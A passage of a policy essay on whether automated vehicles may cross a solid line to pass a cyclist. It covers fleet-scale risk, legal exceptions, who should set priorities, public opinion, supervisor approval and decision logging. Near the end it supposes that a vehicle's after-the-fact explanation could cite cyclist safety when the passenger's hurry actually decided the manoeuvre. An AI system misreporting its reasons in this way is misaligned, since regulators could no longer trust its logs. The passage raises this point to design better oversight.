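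The manufacturer also makes this decision for the whole fleet. Suppose 10,000 vehicles each cross the line once a day to pass a slow cyclist, making 3.65 million crossings a year. At a collision risk of one in a million, the threshold used earlier as an example, the policy would cause three or four collisions a year. If each crossing saved a minute, passengers would gain about 61,000 hours. Whoever approves the policy has to compare these totals, which a single driver never has to do.

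Repetition also multiplies the benefits of a harmless departure across the fleet, so it is not purely an argument for compliance. Tesla could remove its mistake from more than 50,000 cars with one update, while no government could change the habits of 50,000 human drivers that way. The argument supports scrutiny in proportion to fleet size, and that scrutiny could end in approval.

### Why it should sometimes depart

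An expert group advising the European Commission argued in 2020 that traffic rules are a means to road safety, not an end in themselves. Where strict compliance conflicts with safety, the group wanted policymakers and researchers to consider changing the rule, allowing the vehicle to break it, or handing control to a person who can decide. The group's rapporteur, Santoni de Sio, had written with van den Hoven two years earlier that automated vehicles should always be able to comply with traffic rules. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defends breaking a rule when doing so serves the rule's purpose.

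This argument is strongest when obeying the rule endangers somebody. If a child runs into the road and the opposite lane is clear, staying on the near side of the line would defeat the line's purpose. It would be similarly perverse for a vehicle to block an ambulance because making room meant touching a forbidden marking. Defenders of strict compliance could support a narrow written exception for these cases, since few of them would insist on the rule here.

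The case for crossing the line is much weaker when the vehicle is behind a cyclist. An empty lane shows that crossing might not defeat the line's purpose, but it isn't a reason to cross. The reason has to be the passenger's lost time, and an argument from road safety can't establish how much lost time is enough. Someone can therefore consistently support departures from the rule in emergencies and reject this one.

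Governments already trade safety against time when they allow driving at 50 kilometres an hour although 30 would save lives. A defender of crossing could cite this in reply, but a public authority chose that speed limit, so the example supports letting the authority make the trade and gives little support to letting the planner make it.

### Changing the rule instead

If drivers regularly have good reason to cross a line, the government can make crossing legal. Ohio allows a driver to cross a no-passing line to overtake a vehicle travelling at less than half the speed limit, if the driver can do so without speeding and can see far enough ahead. Pennsylvania lets drivers cross a double yellow line to pass a bicycle when the way is clear. These rules apply to human drivers as well as machines, so other road users can learn them.

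The Ohio rule narrowly misses the cyclist case. The cyclist is travelling at half the vehicle's speed, so if the vehicle is driving at the speed limit, the cyclist is at exactly half the limit, and the exception requires less than half. If the cyclist slowed by one mile an hour, the vehicle could legally pass. Any numerical boundary has this effect, but here at least the legislature chose where to put it.

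Amendments to traffic law are slow and differ from place to place. Even when an amendment makes a manoeuvre lawful, the engineer still has to choose how many metres of clear road are enough, and that margin needs approval.

Despite these limits, amendment seems the best remedy for the cyclist case. The situation is common and foreseeable, and human drivers face it too. Amendment also gives the legislature time to hear from cyclists, whereas there is no time to consult anyone when a truck breaks down in a junction.

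### Who should set the priorities?

Legislators have already set a few priorities. The EU regulation gives the highest priority to protecting human life. It forbids weighting people's lives by personal characteristics when some risk to life is unavoidable, and forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants. These requirements resemble the highest-priority rules in a rulebook, but they don't specify how many seconds of delay justify spending one second across a line.

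Under the same regulation, manufacturers define their own criteria for acceptable risk, which the approval authority assesses. A footnote gives a suggested figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. If 10,000 vehicles each drove eight hours a day, that would be about three deaths a year. Because the figure limits only total risk, manufacturers can still choose which risks their vehicles take. One could accept some risk to overtake cyclists while another accepted some to drive in fog, and both would meet the target.

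The UN drafts rely on manufacturers in a similar way. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the drafts depend more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense for systems that are too varied for a single test. But a manufacturer that proposes its own weights has a commercial reason to put its passengers' time ahead of the interests of cyclists, who are not its customers.

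Passengers have an even stronger interest in their own trips. In experiments that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016, people approved of automated vehicles that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in ones that protected their passengers. Those dilemmas are far from ordinary overtaking, but the results suggest that passengers who controlled the setting would move it away from what they endorse for everybody.

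A passenger can still supply facts that nobody else may know, such as that the trip is to a hospital, but should not decide how much extra risk the emergency justifies. Since a passenger who is only running late could falsely claim an emergency, the vehicle would need some check, such as calling an emergency service to confirm the destination.

The affected public includes the people whom both of these options leave out. The British consultation was open to anyone and required no technical expertise. One of its draft principles would have vehicles avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. This limit would give cyclists some protection if surveys or votes influenced the weights.

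The case for each party suggests dividing the decision among them. The legislature should decide which kinds of reason can justify breaking a traffic rule. The manufacturer, which knows the system best, should propose the numbers, and a regulator should approve them after hearing from those who bear the risk. The manufacturer should also answer for the results. This division would also help meet the tracing condition, because named people at the regulator and the manufacturer would have to understand what the vehicle can do before they signed.

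### What the public accepts

Evidence on public opinion so far is more about how safely automated vehicles should drive than about whether they may break rules. The UK Government reports that 56% of respondents to a British consultation favoured holding the vehicles to the standard of a competent and careful human driver, while 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that vehicles could meet this one. In six later workshops, participants moderately supported the standard but often found its wording ambiguous.

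When the government asked in its call for evidence what careful and competent driving involves, respondents mentioned obeying all traffic laws, controlling the vehicle well and paying attention to vulnerable road users. Workshop participants also tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash statistics. A company might therefore lose trust if its vehicles visibly broke a traffic rule, even if they crashed less often than human drivers. However, one respondent warned that overly cautious vehicles could provoke aggressive driving by others.

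None of these answers shows whether people support crossing a line to pass a cyclist. The interview study comes closer, but its participants were experts, and the only one to recommend waiting outright was its legal specialist. A better survey would describe the same crossing to everyone and vary the length of the delay, who benefits and whether the law permits it. If approval were much higher when the crossing was legal, people would be objecting to the vehicle's lack of authority rather than to the risk.

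### What each answer requires of the planner

Under strict compliance, the planner treats the solid line as a hard constraint and needs a safe fallback for situations in which every plan breaks a rule. Strict compliance also affects how engineers train a learned planner. Under the draft British principles, data from human drivers should represent people who follow traffic rules, so a developer would have to remove recordings of illegal overtaking while keeping the legal passes that look much the same.

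An amended rule or a limited list of permitted departures works only if the planner can reliably check each condition. In Ohio, on a road with a 30 mph limit, a cyclist must be travelling below 15 mph before a vehicle may cross the centre line to pass. If the vehicle's estimate of the cyclist's speed can be wrong by 1 mph, it should cross only when it measures less than 14 mph.

For a supervisor to approve a manoeuvre during the trip, the planner has to describe the manoeuvre, the rule it would break and the lawful alternative, because a supervisor cannot approve a set of steering commands. The German procedure would be impractical behind a cyclist, even if the law allowed it there. If the vehicle stopped for 30 seconds to request approval, a cyclist travelling at 7 metres per second would be 210 metres ahead, and the vehicle would catch up half a minute later and have to request approval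 again.

Approval also takes staff. If 100 vehicles ask at once and five supervisors need 30 seconds for each request, the last vehicle waits ten minutes. Waymo had a backlog of this kind during the San Francisco power cut. A regulator would therefore have to approve the conditions and thresholds for common situations in advance, and review them whenever the manufacturer changed the planner enough to alter its choices.

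Any of these arrangements needs a log. The EU regulation already requires the vehicle to record when it intentionally crosses a lane marking, with the time, the position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. But the vehicle has to store the crossing only if certain events follow within 30 seconds, such as a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or an abandoned lane change. A vehicle could therefore cross solid lines every day and keep no record, as long as none of these events followed.

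A regulator who wanted to supervise departures would also need records of the uneventful ones, which show how often the vehicle uses its permission and for whose benefit. Storage should be sufficient, since the regulation recommends room for 2,500 timestamps over six months, or about 14 a day, and a daily crossing would use two. To satisfy Nolte and colleagues' demand for an explicit decision, the vehicle would have to write the entry before it pulled out, using the delay, risk and penalty that the planner actually compared. An explanation written afterwards could give the cyclist's safety as the reason when the passenger's hurry had been the deciding factor.
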